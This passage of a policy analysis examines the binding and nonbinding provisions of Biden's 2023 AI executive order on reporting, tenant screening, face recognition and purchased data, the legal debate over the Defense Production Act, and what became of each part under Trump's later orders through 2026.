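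The R Street Institute made the opposite case in *The Biden administration's latest executive order calls for a bipartisan comprehensive federal*. It called research on these technologies a decisive step towards strong privacy that keeps data useful, for instance in healthcare. Even under a strict privacy law, governments and hospitals would still need such methods to publish statistics and share data for research. Someone can often identify people by combining datasets that each look anonymous, and a ban on doing so is hard to enforce once the data is public. R Street also noted that Congress had worked on a privacy law for a decade with little result, which is a good reason for a president to do what he can in the meantime.

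Both sides also wanted the law. R Street urged Congress to pass one. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on Biden-Harris AI Executive Order* (2023) listed the investment in privacy technology among the order's important effects, and called legislation the most important precursor to protecting vulnerable people from AI. Agencies also had trouble adopting the technologies they already had. Naomi Lefkovitz, a NIST adviser, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024) that gaps in knowledge and support had sometimes held the work back.

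The technical approach makes sense when an agency wants to learn about a group. It is poorly suited to addressing the trade in personal data, because an investigator who buys location records usually wants to know where a particular person went. A tool that hid the individual would defeat the purpose of the purchase, so only a legal limit could protect that person.

### A tenant whom an algorithm rejects

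Suppose a woman applies for a flat in November 2023, and the landlord turns her down because a screening company's software has confused her with someone who was evicted. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires the landlord to tell her that a screening report contributed to the decision and who supplied it, and she can ask for a copy and dispute the mistake. If the software disadvantages a group that the Fair Housing Act protects, she may also be able to complain to HUD or sue.

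Those rights can be hard to use. The ACLU cited a Connecticut case in which the rejection letter gave no reason except that a screening report existed. In July 2023 a judge held the screening company liable for wilfully failing to provide a way to request the file.

The order required HUD to issue guidance by 27 April 2024. She would have lost the flat long before then, but her lawyer could cite the guidance, HUD's investigators could follow it, and a cautious landlord might stop relying on the score. The order only encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which helps enforce the credit-reporting law, to issue its own guidance.

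The order would not entitle a renter rejected by screening software to an explanation of her score or a human review, and it would not require the screening company to test its software for bias. OMB's minimum practices include notice and human consideration, but they apply to federal agencies, not private landlords. The order would do more for her if software also rejected her application for food stamps, because it required the Agriculture Department to write guidance on human appeals and on auditing individual decisions.

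The ACLU's proposals might have helped the tenant more. The ACLU wanted agencies to set standards for audits, notice and human alternatives in the industries they regulate, and to require or encourage companies to assess their systems. But if an agency had only encouraged companies to act, the tenant's landlord could have ignored the standards.

### A man whom police software misidentifies

City police who run a picture from a shop's camera through face recognition could arrest a man who was nowhere near the shop, and the risk of this may depend partly on his race. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites NIST's finding that many algorithms had false-match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others.

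The order's main response to his case is the Attorney General's report, due by 29 October 2024. The report might recommend that police never arrest someone based on a match alone, but that would help others only if their city's police adopted the advice. OMB's minimum practices do not apply to cities, and the order attaches no conditions to the federal money that may have paid for the software.

Section 7.1(c) also told the Attorney General to review, and if appropriate reassess, the Justice Department's capacity to investigate officers who use AI to deprive people of their rights. The criminal statute it cites applies only to officers who act wilfully, which probably excludes a detective who carelessly believed the software. The man could still sue the police under the Constitution, as he could before the order.

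He would have somewhat more protection if a federal officer had run the search, because the agency would have to assess the software for discrimination and monitor its performance, unless the software was part of a national security system. OMB's practices also include human consideration, but this might add little, because in the known wrongful arrests an officer or a witness had usually looked at the match and agreed with it.

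Notice could help him more. Police did not tell the court about the software in Kimberlee Williams's case, and a defence lawyer cannot challenge a search that nobody has disclosed. The 2022 policing order called for guidelines on what the authorities should disclose about the accuracy and disparate impact of such technology in individual cases, and the Attorney General's report was supposed to address those guidelines. If police followed them, his lawyer might be able to challenge the match while he was still in jail, but neither order required city police to disclose anything.

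## Why company reporting was mandatory and many protections were not

The order legally required a company training a large enough model to report it, but offered a tenant rejected by screening software, or a man misidentified by police software, little beyond guidance addressed to other people. One explanation is influence, with the better-connected camp winning more binding language. Another is legal authority, since a president needs a statute to oblige a company to act. Police and intelligence agencies may also have resisted limits on their own work. Each explanation implies different wording in particular clauses, so the text can help to distinguish between them.

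### Grading the verbs

The instructions in the Federal Register text fall into four grades:

- **4:** someone outside the federal government must do something ("shall require" companies to report)
- **3:** an agency must produce something ("shall" issue, publish or submit)
- **2:** an agency must think about doing something ("shall consider")
- **1:** a regulator may think about it if it wishes ("is encouraged to consider")

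Each clause gets the highest grade its wording guarantees if officials obey it. The cloud rules get a 3 because the order required Commerce only to propose duties for companies.

| Provision | Key words | Grade | Power behind it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on the largest models (4.2(a)(i)) | Commerce "shall require" | 4 | Defense Production Act |
| Reports on computing clusters (4.2(a)(ii)) | Commerce "shall require" | 4 | Defense Production Act |
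| Checks on foreign cloud customers (4.2(c)–(d)) | Commerce must "propose regulations" | 3 | Emergency-powers law |
| Safeguards for government AI (10.1(b)) | OMB "shall issue guidance" | 3 | President's control of agencies |
| Tenant-screening guidance (7.3(c)) | Housing secretary "shall" issue it | 3 | President's control of agencies |
| Report on AI in criminal justice (7.1(b)) | Attorney General "shall" submit it | 3 | President's control of agencies |
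| Review of data that agencies buy (9(a)) | OMB "shall" evaluate | 3 | President's control of agencies |
| Help for local civil-rights investigators (7.1(a)) | Attorney General "shall" consider it | 2 | President's control of agencies |
| Promoting best practices for employers (6(b)) | Agencies "shall consider" it | 2 | President's control of agencies |
| Bias checks on lending models (7.3(b)) | Regulators "are encouraged to consider" | 1 | Regulators' own statutes |
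| Competition in AI markets (5.3(a)) | FTC "is encouraged to consider" | 1 | FTC's own statutes |

Both grade 4 provisions rest on the Defense Production Act, and no provision on discrimination, privacy or policing is graded above 3. Grade 3 provisions vary widely, though. OMB's guidance had to include practices that agencies must follow, while the Attorney General's report only had to include advice.

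Some provisions that favored industry were also weakly worded. Many of the visa instructions only required agencies to consider a change. Section 8 encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to consider how AI could improve the sharing of radio spectrum. Section 10.1(f) "discouraged" agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI. This was useful to companies hoping to sell chatbots to the government, but Biden could have forbidden such bans.

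### One instruction with two verbs

Section 7.3(c) contains the order's closest comparison between a requirement and a request. In one sentence, it says that the housing secretary "shall", and the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to", issue guidance on tenant screening. Both provisions cover the same subject and would protect the same people, but the secretary belongs to the president's cabinet, while the director runs an independent regulatory agency. The president's weaker legal authority over independent agencies explains the difference in wording more easily than industry influence does.

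The same change occurs in the safety section, although the influence explanation predicts strong wording throughout. Section 4.3 required officials to take steps towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. It only encouraged independent agencies, which include the regulators of nuclear plants and telephone networks, to consider doing so.

The order's nonbinding language could still have effects. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) told a House subcommittee that encouragement from the president who nominated the FTC's commissioners would usually produce results. Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, also warned companies not to ignore voluntary guidance. The commission has cited established best practices when arguing that a hacked company treated its customers unfairly, and courts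 could use NIST's testing standards to judge whether a developer was negligent.

The order gave landlords and data brokers no new duties because Biden needed a statute to impose them, not because some regulators were independent. Congress had passed no general privacy law. It had come close in 2022, but Republicans wanted the federal law to override California's, and some Democrats, especially Californians, objected. Bruce Reed, who later ran the drafting of the order, had helped write the California law. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, the White House chose not to force the issue because it needed congressional leaders for other priorities. The lack of a privacy law limited what Biden could do in 2023, but politics was part of the reason there was still no law.

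### What the Defense Production Act allows

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers. Title I of the Act lets a president make companies put defence contracts first, and appears to let him control the distribution of materials and services. Title III provides money to expand production. Section 705, in Title VII, lets him require reports from "any person" when he considers them necessary or appropriate for carrying out the Act.

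The order does not specify which of these powers it uses. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, concluded that the order relies mainly on section 705, partly because it repeats that section's references to information, reports and records. The Commerce Department confirmed this in a proposed rule that September (Federal Register, 2024). The department normally uses section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and it had last surveyed American AI companies in 1994.

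Section 705 lets officials collect information but not ban a product, so it could support mandatory reports but little else that campaigners wanted. The Act's broad definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but a landlord's screening software would still be hard to fit within it. This may be why the interim list of tests omitted discrimination, which the companies' July commitments had included. Drafters who cared mainly about security would probably have omitted it too, so the omission does not show whether legal limits or influence caused it.

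### The legal objections

The objectors were mostly Republican politicians and free-market groups. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing at which Chilson spoke, called the use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal", according to the U.S. House of Representatives record. She cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) later asked Commerce to withdraw its proposed rule because the foundation thought it could stifle innovation and expose companies' confidential information.

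Chilson mainly argued that the Act exists to promote production. He said officials usually conduct section 705 surveys to find out where public money should expand production, but AI was already advancing quickly and new duties would, if anything, slow it down. He also pointed out that many of the harms the order mentions, such as fraud and discrimination, are ordinary subjects for legislation and have little to do with defence supplies.

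Commerce replied that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies were developing powerful models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. It could then decide whether to support particular models or pay for better safeguards. Bullock and colleagues added that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as machining its components. A 2018 survey of suppliers for a military transport aircraft, also conducted under section 705, included more than ten pages on their security spending.

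This defence is convincing on reliability and theft. It is weaker on tests of whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons, because the obvious use of those results is to protect the public rather than to equip the armed forces. Commerce could still rely on the Act's broad definition of national defence.

The objection that there was no emergency is weaker, because section 705 does not require one, as Bullock and colleagues noted. Senator Mike Rounds raised the objection in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024), and Mace and Chilson agreed with him. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would limit a president's use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. Its sponsors would hardly need to add that condition if the Act already contained it. The order did cite an emergency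 declared in 2015 over cyberattacks for the cloud rules, because the emergency-powers law requires one.

Mace also complained that the new power had no logical end. Section 705 was then due to expire in September 2025, so Congress could have stopped the reports by letting it lapse. Her objection was stronger when applied to how long companies would have to keep reporting. Even Bullock and colleagues, who found the public objections "legally dubious", thought the continuing requirement unusual. Earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at one time, whereas the order required information on "an ongoing basis". Commerce proposed quarterly reports, which a company could stop only after seven consecutive quarters with nothing new to declare. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected to even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 as an inappropriate intrusion into business.

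Chilson argued on constitutional grounds that the president could not act before Congress, which makes the laws and was considering 78 bills on AI. But pending bills do not take away a power that Congress has already granted, so his argument depends on whether section 705 covers these reports. A court might have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear wording from Congress before they let the executive branch claim vast powers. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Supreme Court recently used this doctrine against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would be less of a threat to the reporting rules, since section 705 explicitly mentions reports and the duty was small.

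Some of the criticism was about policy rather than law. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden inconsistent for applying the Act to AI developers but not using it to speed up environmental permits for chip factories.

Nobody had sued over the reports by July 2024, and Trump revoked the order six months later. A court would probably have upheld a single survey, though whether it would have upheld quarterly reports with no fixed end is less certain.

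In February 2026 the Trump administration threatened to use the Act more forcefully. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke it unless the company accepted Pentagon terms that would remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably meant Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Republicans had called overreach. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act did not cover AI at all, though the power to require reports does not imply a power to make a company retrain its model.

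Free-market critics have been more consistent. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticises presidents of both parties for turning the Act into a general tool for intervening in the economy. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration planned to use it to increase petrol and diesel production. Repeated use by both parties makes Biden's reading of the Act seem less unusual, but does not make that reading lawful.

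### Whether the companies won a duty for themselves

The order's strongest wording applied to the leading AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose their training and safety tests, and Politico reported that industry advocates opposed the requirement. This conflicts with the simplest version of the influence explanation, in which the leading companies got what they wanted.

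The reporting burden was light, however. Commerce estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that its proposed rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one person. A rule that requires so little work would do little to keep out competitors, though a critic could argue that a captured regulator would write this sort of rule because it looks strict and demands almost nothing of the companies it covers.

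A better version of this argument is that security researchers were responsible for the reporting rule. They wanted duties for companies and, at RAND, helped draft the order's reporting section. They got mandatory reporting, where section 705 was available, but not mandatory independent assessment before release, which section 705 does not clearly authorise. This suggests that the law limited what they could achieve.

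The law was not an absolute limit, though. Bullock and colleagues describe how a president could try to use Title I to create a partial licensing system by directing scarce chips to companies that met safety conditions. They consider this unprecedented and unlikely, and Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used this power to allocate goods since the Korean War. Biden chose the least aggressive of the available powers, which fits the administration's preference for a "light touch" better than it fits the idea that advocates of strict safety rules were in control.

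The legal explanation is weaker for federal contractors. A 1965 order by President Lyndon Johnson already barred them from discriminating in employment, so presidents had an established way to impose civil-rights duties on private companies. Biden could have tried to require contractors to test their hiring software for bias. Instead, he told the Labor Department in Section 7.3(a) to write guidance for them.

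Bullock and colleagues included contract conditions among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI. But courts had recently blocked Biden's attempt to require contractors' staff to be vaccinated against Covid-19, and a rule on hiring software might have met a similar challenge. Using the Defense Production Act to require safety reports also carried a legal risk, which the administration accepted. This is some evidence that safety reports had a higher priority than bias testing, and influence may be one reason why.

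The order's decision to make company reporting mandatory, but not many protections, is weaker evidence that the large AI companies set that priority. Microsoft had itself suggested a duty for the government's AI suppliers, and the order did not impose that either. Instead, it told OMB to develop a way to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with OMB's guidance.

### Police and intelligence agencies

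Limits on the president's legal authority don't explain the lack of binding protections in federal policing. Biden could have told the FBI and the border agencies, without a new statute, not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone. In his 2022 policing order, he had already given federal agencies instructions on testing such tools for accuracy and unequal effects. Even Chilson, who thought much of the AI order unlawful, said it was on its strongest legal ground when it dealt with the government's own use of AI. He cited section 7.1(b), the clause on criminal justice, which calls for a report.

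The personal data that agencies buy is a similar case, since Biden could have restricted at least some of those purchases himself.

The leniency towards police began before the AI companies' 2023 meetings with officials, so those meetings cannot explain it. The Blueprint of October 2022 had already taken what *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* calls a "lighter-touch approach to law enforcement". It alarmed campaigners by suggesting that principles such as transparency might need a different interpretation in law enforcement. The White House invited the four chief executives seven months later. Companies that sell software to police could have lobbied separately, but the published accounts of the drafting do not describe such lobbying.

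A reasonable argument for treating some police work differently is that detectives cannot tell a suspect in advance that they are using software to follow him. But that argument does not apply to checking whether the software is accurate, or to telling a defendant afterwards how the police found him.

Resistance inside the government fits these facts better. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's account of how hard officials found the subject supports this explanation, as does the national security exemption, which covers more than civil-rights safeguards. Section 4.1 leaves AI in national security systems out of NIST's guidelines on red-teaming, and section 10.1(a) leaves it out of the work of the council coordinating agencies' use of AI. If one outside camp had simply defeated another, the exemption would probably have appeared only in the civil-rights provisions. Its presence in the safety section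 too suggests that security agencies wanted to make their own rules on every subject.

A drafter could have copied much of the exemption's wording from earlier policy without anyone at the Pentagon asking for it. Federal law has long treated national security systems separately, and Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government also left them out. There was an alternative, as Faiza Patel suggested in Just Security: the order could have applied its principles to national security work while relaxing the procedures. It is unknown whether an agency blocked that option.

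Habit is a less convincing explanation for the gap on policing, because the 2022 order had set a precedent for firmer instructions. The White House's own views may have mattered there. Reed had been an architect of the Clinton administration's 1994 crime bill and came from a tough-on-crime wing of the Democratic Party. His record from the 1990s is weak evidence of what he wanted in 2023, especially as he had since become much more critical of the technology industry. But if he and Biden were already reluctant to restrict the police, law-enforcement agencies would not have needed to resist much.

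## What became of each part before and after the repeal

Federal agencies had less than fifteen months to carry out the 2023 order before President Trump revoked it. They finished many of the reports and guidance documents it called for, but not the permanent rule on reporting by AI developers. By December 2026 Trump had brought back government review of the most powerful models as a voluntary system. He had also kept a shorter list of safeguards for the government's own AI, but much less of the work on discrimination remained.

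### Commerce's compulsory survey

The Commerce Department sent its first compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, the survey went to companies the department had identified as developing, or planning to develop, dual-use foundation models. In an Associated Press interview published by Carrier Management (2024), Ben Buchanan said the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar". The order only required companies to report and did not set a safety bar for them to meet.

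A year after the signing, the Department of Commerce reported that developers had told it about their red-team results and their plans to train powerful models. The law keeps these submissions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned much that the companies had not already published.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to follow the survey with quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter and the company's plans for the next six months. The proposal also narrowed the duty on owners of computing clusters. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, and in measuring a cluster's computing power it did not count the faster chip speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which a chip can skip half the work.

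The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, called the proposal a promising first step. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) questioned the proposal's reliance on computing thresholds.

The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed reporting rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in November. Trump revoked the order 101 days after the comment deadline, and the rule never took effect. Members of Congress had criticised the reporting duty, which had no end date. Only one survey is known to have been conducted under it.

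The repeal removed Commerce's instruction to collect reports but not its power to do so. Commerce holds its survey authority under an order that President Obama signed in 2012, so it could lawfully have kept asking AI developers for information, but the new administration did not want it to.

### The testing institute that changed its name

Companies' testing agreements with the government outlasted the reporting duty. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST soon after Biden signed the order. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. These agreements did not depend on the order, so the companies could continue them after the repeal.

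In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept its voluntary agreements and its testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, later cited this testing as a reason not to create new legal powers.

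Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements in May 2026. People at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House on a wider review system, partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Voluntary testing thus had support from both sides, because it let officials examine new models and gave companies an argument against regulation.

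### Other parts of the safety section

The order postponed a decision on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of these models but not restrict them for the time being. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged developers to release open models. Open models therefore remained unrestricted under both presidents, as Meta, start-ups and academic researchers had wanted.

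The measures on gene synthesis also survived in part. Biden's science office published its screening framework in April 2024. Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace it, and his Action Plan proposed enforcing the screening requirement on federally funded researchers instead of relying on sellers' assurances. This proposal was closer than Biden's framework to what RAND's Jeff Alstott had asked for in 2023.

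The order's general computing threshold reappeared in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state.

### How lobbying delayed the June 2026 order

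Trump's policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked Hassett. Officials settled on a draft order that would let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release.

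Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony when some of them were already travelling to Washington. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, attributes the reversal to calls from David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, and from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that the voluntary process would work as a licensing system and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

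The industry was as divided as it had been in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the draft. Musk's company had agreed to let the Commerce Department test its models just over two weeks before he lobbied against the order, so he probably objected to the new process rather than to all government testing.

Many Republican voters wanted something stricter. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, and 87 per cent thought the government should be able to block a model that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so the exact figures warrant caution. Still, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter asking Trump to test and approve powerful models.

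Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order. *Trump signs order designed to give government early look* (Duncan and Zakrzewski, 2026) describes a meeting on 1 June at which Trump worked out a compromise, with Sacks joining by phone. The final text was largely the same as the rejected draft, except that lobbying had cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

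### Voluntary access in place of compulsory reports

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It differs from the 2023 reporting duty in almost every respect.

| | 2023 order | June 2026 order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies' obligation | Compulsory reports | Voluntary participation |
| Legal basis for the duty | Defense Production Act | None, since there is no duty |
| What officials receive | Information, including the company's test results | Access to the model itself |
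| Models covered | A public computing threshold, at first | A classified threshold for hacking ability |
| Who sets or applies the threshold | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| Timing | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to selected partners |

Access to the model may be more useful than a report, because government testers can look for dangers the developer missed. Alstott wanted independent assessment in 2023, but Biden's order did not require it. The 2026 order also measures what a model can do instead of using computation as a proxy.

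The classified test covers only cyber abilities, so a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon without qualifying for review. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, objected that secrecy would prevent most researchers from knowing whether their model qualified.

A company can also refuse, since Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argued that Trump could not have imposed such a system without relying on a statute, and the order cites none.

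CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that Trump's order would change much, since five major developers had already agreed to testing by Commerce. But the order moved the leading role from Commerce to the NSA, with Commerce only to be consulted. This benefited the security agencies, whose own work was largely exempt from the 2023 order's rules.

### Pressure behind the voluntary system

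Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used a different law, on export controls, to tell Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that officials had not yet set up the classified testing process. An essay in the *Harvard Law Review* questions whether export rules covered what Commerce was trying to do.

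On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". Officials approved a wider release in July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events together as a licensing system without a law behind it. The center opposes Trump on many subjects, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute reached a similar view, calling the emerging system "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's.

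The OpenAI case is better evidence for this argument. Commerce gave Anthropic an order under a separate law, but OpenAI accepted a delay it said it did not want without any public legal order. It may have shared officials' security concerns, or it may have feared the treatment Anthropic had just received. Either way, companies had less freedom to refuse in practice than the order's text suggests.

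The administration finished the detailed framework in August and briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models and seems to leave out open-weight models. This could help open developers by sparing them a review, or hurt them if customers prefer models that appear to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open models that worry officials most.

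*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asking the White House to publish the AI review rules. Their case is stronger than the similar complaint about Biden's order, because anyone could read that order's thresholds, and Commerce invited comments on its proposed rule in 2024. In 2026, the largest companies could prepare for a review whose rules many of their competitors had not seen.

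### OMB's safeguards for government AI

The 2023 order's most important result for civil rights was a memo that OMB issued on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. It applied to federal AI that could affect people's rights or safety, including face matching and crime prediction by federal police. Agencies had until 1 December to follow the memo's minimum practices or stop using any system that did not meet them.

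Agencies had to follow the practices listed in the order, such as notice, human review and checks for discrimination. They also had to test a system in realistic conditions, assess its likely effects and have it independently evaluated. If rights were at stake, they had to let people opt out where practicable. An agency that could not reduce a system's risks to an acceptable level had to stop using it, much as campaigners had asked in 2023.

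The memo had two large gaps. It exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems, and it let an agency's own chief AI officer waive a required practice if following it would increase risk overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to explain each waiver to OMB, but an employee of the agency that wanted the tool still made the first decision.

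Agencies also got extensions of up to a year for most of the AI uses that could affect rights or safety. A government-wide list in December 2024 included 227 such uses among more than 1,700 in total. As a result, few of the systems that mattered most to civil-rights groups had to meet the full requirements before the repeal.

### Intelligence, policing and purchased data

Biden signed the separate national security memorandum on 24 October 2024, almost a year after the order. An accompanying framework banned several uses of AI. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or ethnicity solely from biometric data, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Other sensitive uses required testing and human oversight, though agencies could waive those requirements.

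These bans were more specific than anything in the 2023 order. They partly addressed the complaint of Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, who argued that intelligence work should follow the same principles as the rest of government. Agencies still mostly policed their own compliance, often in secret.

The Justice Department published its report on AI in criminal justice on 3 December 2024, five weeks late and seven weeks before the repeal. Its recommendations covered face recognition but were not binding on police departments. The department had separately adopted an interim policy in December 2023 that barred its own agents from treating a face-recognition match as sole proof of identity, but this was an internal policy that a later administration could change without publicity.

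OMB's review of purchased data got no further than a public consultation. In October 2024, OMB asked how agencies should handle commercially available information that identifies people, and it took comments until 16 December. No government-wide guidance followed. The director of national intelligence had issued a framework for the intelligence agencies in May 2024, which added safeguards for sensitive data but let the agencies keep buying commercial data.

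### What the repeal ended

Trump revoked the AI order and Biden's 2022 policing order on the same day. This removed both the 2023 instructions on criminal justice and the earlier policy they relied on.

Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel the guidance agencies have written under it. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which Trump signed three days after revoking Biden's order, therefore directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Where the law allowed, they had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "global AI dominance".

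Changes in civil-rights policy weakened the discrimination provisions at least as much as the repeal did. In April 2024 the Labor Department published guidance on federal contractors' use of AI in hiring, and in May the housing department published guidance on tenant screening. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked the 1965 order that barred contractors from discriminating, which was the main basis for the Labor Department's guidance. In April 2025 he told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintentional harm to particular groups.

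OMB's safeguards fared better. Instead of cancelling them, Trump ordered OMB to revise them within 60 days, partly because a 2020 law requires OMB to guide agencies on AI. The new memo, M-25-21, came out on 3 April 2025, ten days late.

The OMB memo kept chief AI officers, waivers, public lists of AI systems, and the rule that agencies must stop using systems that do not comply. For "high-impact" AI, it still requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. It dropped the specific duties to notify people of adverse decisions, to offer an opt-out and to look for discrimination, although agencies may still find bias when they test a system. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

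In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and criticised models that promoted diversity policies. Civil-rights groups had wanted Biden to use federal contracts to make companies test for bias. Trump's order showed that a president could put conditions on AI purchases, though his conditions dealt with the content of a chatbot's answers rather than its effects on tenants or job applicants.

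### The order against state AI laws

As federal protection shrank, state law became more important. In 2024 Colorado had passed an act requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions about jobs, housing and similar matters did not discriminate. In December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump cited the act as an example of excessive regulation and argued that it might force models to produce false results.

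Because an executive order cannot strike down a state law, this one gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money, and agencies had to determine whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants. Biden's order had not told agencies to consider such conditions for police grants.

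Trump's order also treated independent regulators differently. In 2023 Biden "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission to consider acting. Trump wrote that its chairman "shall" issue a policy statement within 90 days, even though the Supreme Court had not yet confirmed that he could dismiss commissioners at will. The difference suggests that Biden's softer wording reflected his view of presidential power as well as the law.

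Both parts of the 2023 order were at risk. The Colorado act resembled what civil-rights groups had wanted. Commerce also had to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force AI developers to disclose information, which could lead to a dispute over California's reporting rules. The administration's planned bill to override state laws had to exempt those governing the states' own use of AI, which would seem to protect limits on face recognition by state police. But this exception applied only to the bill, not to the task force's lawsuits.

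### The ban on unlawful surveillance

Biden's national security memorandum outlasted his AI order by more than sixteen months. Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

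In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees the memorandum as part of a move towards more restraint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's civil-liberties language "lip service".

EPIC has the better case on surveillance. The ban on unlawful surveillance covers only what was already illegal, so it does not affect the many location records that an agency can legally buy. Biden's framework had prohibited particular practices even where the law might have allowed them, but Trump rescinded it. The privacy language also became narrower. The 2023 order asked for safeguards for "United States persons", a legal term that includes permanent residents, while the new memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens".

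The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was to be consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with OMB's rules for other agencies. A strong policy could introduce the testing and human oversight that Patel had wanted. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, so the public may not see all the rules.

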